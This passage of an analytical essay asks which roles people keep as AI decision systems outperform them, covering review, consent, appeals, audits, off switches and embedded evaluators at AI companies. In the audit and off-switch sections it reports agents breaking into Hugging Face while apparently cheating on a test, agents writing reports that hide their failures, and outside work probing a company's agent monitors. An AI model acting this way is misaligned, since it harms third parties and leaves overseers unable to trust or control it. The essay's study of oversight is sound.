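| Choose aims and trade-offs | The standing of those who must live with the result | Remains |
| Hear appeals | Fairness to the loser, and authority to make exceptions | Weakens |
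| Answer for harm | Having something to lose | Remains |
| Audit samples | Independence and access to outcomes | Weakens |
| Stop the system | Control over it, and time to act | Remains |

### Catching errors and supplying facts

By the override formula, if the system is more accurate than a reviewer, she makes the results worse by always insisting on her own answer. She could still help if she could recognise some kind of case where she does better than the system, but the thought experiment rules that out.

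Nobody can be sure that a system will stay accurate, since a hospital might start to see a new kind of patient or an update might break something. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep measuring the system's accuracy, but not to let each reviewer overrule it. The physicians in the heart-sound study mostly failed to notice that their AI was getting worse as they listened to 40 recordings in a row. A second AI that someone else built from different data might be better at detecting a decline.

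People are still useful for supplying facts, because the system is more accurate than they are only when both have the same information. It can't take the baker's hotel contract into account until someone enters it. The loan officer who phones him can therefore still provide evidence, though the system will weigh it better than she would.

Even this role shrinks if the system can phone the baker itself. People would keep an advantage where establishing a fact requires a physical examination, or where someone will confide only in another person. A nurse may also notice a bruise that nobody thought to ask about. These advantages come from being physically present and trusted, and a system could acquire some of them through sensors, robots or long acquaintance.

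### The case for taking people out of the decision

Many companies promise to keep humans in the loop. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out that this assumes people make better decisions than AI, which isn't always true. Where it is false, there is a simple argument against involving them:

1. The point of reading a scan is to get the diagnosis right.
2. On some kinds of scan, AI alone is more accurate than a doctor who uses AI.
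3. Adding the doctor to those cases causes wrong diagnoses, and patients suffer for them.
4. Therefore, the AI should read those scans alone.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled support the second step, since adding people usually lowered accuracy on tasks where the AI was better. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol start from similar evidence in *Beyond Assistance* (2025), but they don't want to remove doctors altogether. They propose that radiologists and AI do separate work, in one of three ways:

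- The AI goes first, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and handles the follow-up.
- The clinic divides the cases. The AI reads some alone, the radiologist reads others alone, and they share the rest.

In the thought experiment, assigning each scan to whichever reader is more accurate, the radiologist or the AI, would leave the radiologist with no scans to read. A doctor who examines the patient while the AI reads the scan would still have a job, because her examination provides information that isn't in the image.

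The argument for letting AI decide without a doctor is stronger for reading scans than for choosing treatments, where accuracy is not all that matters. The argument also relies on averages from past cases. If the AI alone decides the scans it classifies with high confidence, nobody sees its mistakes on them, and radiologists may lose skill because they no longer see ordinary cases. A clinic could address both problems by having radiologists read a random sample of scans, without letting them overrule the AI on every case. Having a doctor review every scan adds expense without protecting patients if her decisions make the results worse.

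### Consent, preferences and aims

Predicting that a person would consent does not replace asking them. If a system could predict with 99 percent accuracy which patients would agree to an operation, a surgeon who operated without asking would still wrong even a patient who would have said yes. The patient's answer counts because it is his body, whether or not he is a good judge of surgery.

When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to say what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that these surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Some ethicists have proposed building a system trained on the patient's letters and past choices, which might do better. Accuracy should count for a lot, since the relatives are trying to answer a question about the patient. But a patient may also have wanted his wife to decide, whatever she chose,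 and then her accuracy would matter less.

Choosing aims doesn't depend on accuracy either. In the lending example, the officer's review was worthwhile only if a default cost the bank less than three times as much as turning away a good payer. The system can estimate both costs in money, but those estimates don't determine how much the bank should care about the people it turns away.

Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against letting it intercept incoming missiles when there is no time to wait. As a case in between, he imagined a plane on its way to bomb South Korea and asked how sure a system would have to be before it acted without a person. Unlike whether the plane is about to attack, how sure the system should be before shooting it down has no checkable answer. People can still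 set that threshold beforehand, without anyone being in the loop when the plane arrives.

We could not check whether a system that outperforms people at medicine and engineering is also better at moral questions, because we would have no known correct answers to compare with its own. It may be better, if some moral questions have right answers, but accuracy at reading medical scans is weak evidence of good judgement about whom to kill.

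A more practical worry is that people could keep the choice in name only. A minister who picks from three options, all written by a system that can out-argue champion debaters, may have little real choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that handing over decisions isn't by itself a loss of control, since people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The minister would be in a much better position if she could get options from another source and reverse the policy later.

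### A right to a human decision

The baker might appeal because the bank has his income wrong. Or he might accept every figure and argue that a rule against lending to people who have missed a payment shouldn't apply to someone who missed one while in hospital. In the thought experiment, the system would handle the income complaint better than a person would. But whether to make an exception has no checkable answer, so he has a stronger claim to put that argument to a person with authority over the rule.

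Some people want a broader right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for it: that people are more accurate, that those affected should be able to take part and hear reasons, that decisions the state makes by machine are not reasoned or individual enough, and that such decisions harm society more widely. He finds that none justifies a general right. Human officials often fall short in the same ways, for instance when they refuse an application with a form letter.

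Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which people could enforce in court. A system is calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, about 26 in 100 loan applicants default among those whose risk it puts at 26 percent. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and discrimination. It could help someone refused by a badly built system more than having a person sign off on the refusal.

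Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who put much less weight on accuracy, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be tried and sent to prison herself, which can't happen to a machine. Meg Leta Jones's point about dignity is similar, since a person might object to a machine sorting him even if it did so correctly.

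This reply is most convincing for criminal punishment, where the state acts in the name of citizens. It is less convincing in the baker's case, because a loan officer may never need a business loan and the bank doesn't act on the baker's behalf. Even in court, an innocent defendant would have reason to prefer a machine that is wrong in 1 case in 100 to a jury that is wrong in 5. If the right exists to protect the defendant's dignity, he should be able to waive it.

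Experiments suggest that people prefer human decisions, though not always because of qualities unique to humans. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans considered human judges fairer than AI judges, all else equal. This difference was related to how accurate and thorough they expected the decision to be, rather than to warmer human qualities. The gap in perceived fairness narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that was easier to understand. If people came to believe that a machine was more accurate, some of their objection might disappear.

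Accuracy alone may not persuade patients to accept a computer in place of a doctor. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26 percent when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. Many students apparently feared that a computer would overlook what was unusual about them.

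People are also more willing to accept AI when they can see that a human is involved. Johann Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust a system more if they hear a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Public acceptance is therefore a poor test of whether oversight works. It can justify offering a human hearing to people who want one, but not having a reviewer they never meet check every decision just to reassure them.

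### Responsibility, audits and the off switch

Someone has to answer for harm however accurate the system is, because even rare mistakes have victims. A bank can pay compensation and its directors can lose their jobs, while punishing a program would mean little to the baker. If the bank chose the system and profits from it, the bank can answer for refusing him even when no person approved the decision. A low-paid reviewer who couldn't have known better would only absorb the blame, as a "moral crumple zone". If companies treat fines as a business cost and only a named person will take care, the law could name the executive who decided to use the system.

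Auditing becomes harder as systems improve. To be about 95 percent confident that a system is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors. If she misjudges one case in 100, she will report about 300 errors that aren't there. Her judgment therefore can't serve as the reference label for a system so much more accurate than she is. She has to compare its outputs with what happened, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans.

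People outside an AI company can still offer independence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Outsiders can find such weaknesses without being better than the AI at everything, because they look where the company hasn't.

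Human auditors increasingly need AI to do their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analyses often left out key details, were wrong or were overconfident. The agents under investigation may also hide evidence. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures, so an auditor needs logs that the agents can't edit.

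People keep the power to stop a system so that they can control it, and the Hugging Face attack shows why a system's accuracy can't replace that control. The agents were skilled enough to break in, which made their unwanted behaviour more dangerous. A more capable system might also identify more accurately than people when it should be switched off, in which case people would sometimes stop it needlessly. Needless stops are acceptable as long as a pause does much less harm than letting a harmful system run, which would be true of a research agent but perhaps not of a system that runs a power grid.

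Stopping one system may also achieve less than it seems to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted its Astra model on 7 August after finding early evidence of critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. This limited the risky model, as OpenAI intended, but researchers found other uses for the computers. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

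### What AI developers say people still do

AI companies are a useful test case for these roles because they use their own newest models. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

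By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

People also still correct the agents, or at least steer them. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's account doesn't separate interventions that fixed a mistake from those that added a fact or changed the goal. In the thought experiment, only interventions that fix mistakes would disappear.

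OpenAI's evidence that people still choose the aims is weaker. It reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but a large decision can take very little text, as when a researcher asks an agent for five ideas and pursues the first.

Anthropic published its own index that month of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and people still supervised this work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, while Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

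Such figures warrant some caution. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The September index is a different measure, so these criticisms don't automatically apply to it, but it also comes from the company it describes.

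Companies have a growing incentive to cut back on checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go at most ten times faster unless the company shortens the review.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now. They could choose the aims and check samples of the output, but they couldn't check all of it.

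OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

Outside auditors could check such accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had largely fulfilled the pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had agreed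 to a narrower arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

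Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Another evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that a firm should not be embedded at a company it assesses if it has other significant business with that company.

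OpenAI's arrangements began on 16 November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and involve four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control, and whether anyone could detect it.
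- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to find behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's team sees less than an employee would. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that nobody on the team has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

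Apollo did win a useful right to explain what it couldn't check. It can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused.

Gyges argues that even METR's fuller access at Anthropic is no meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses these ties, but it still criticised Anthropic's February report, which is some evidence that it can be independent. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't make Anthropic stop training it, so it is an auditor rather than an arbiter.

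OpenAI's four assessors have the same limitation and a narrower task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei listed that check first when he described the job.
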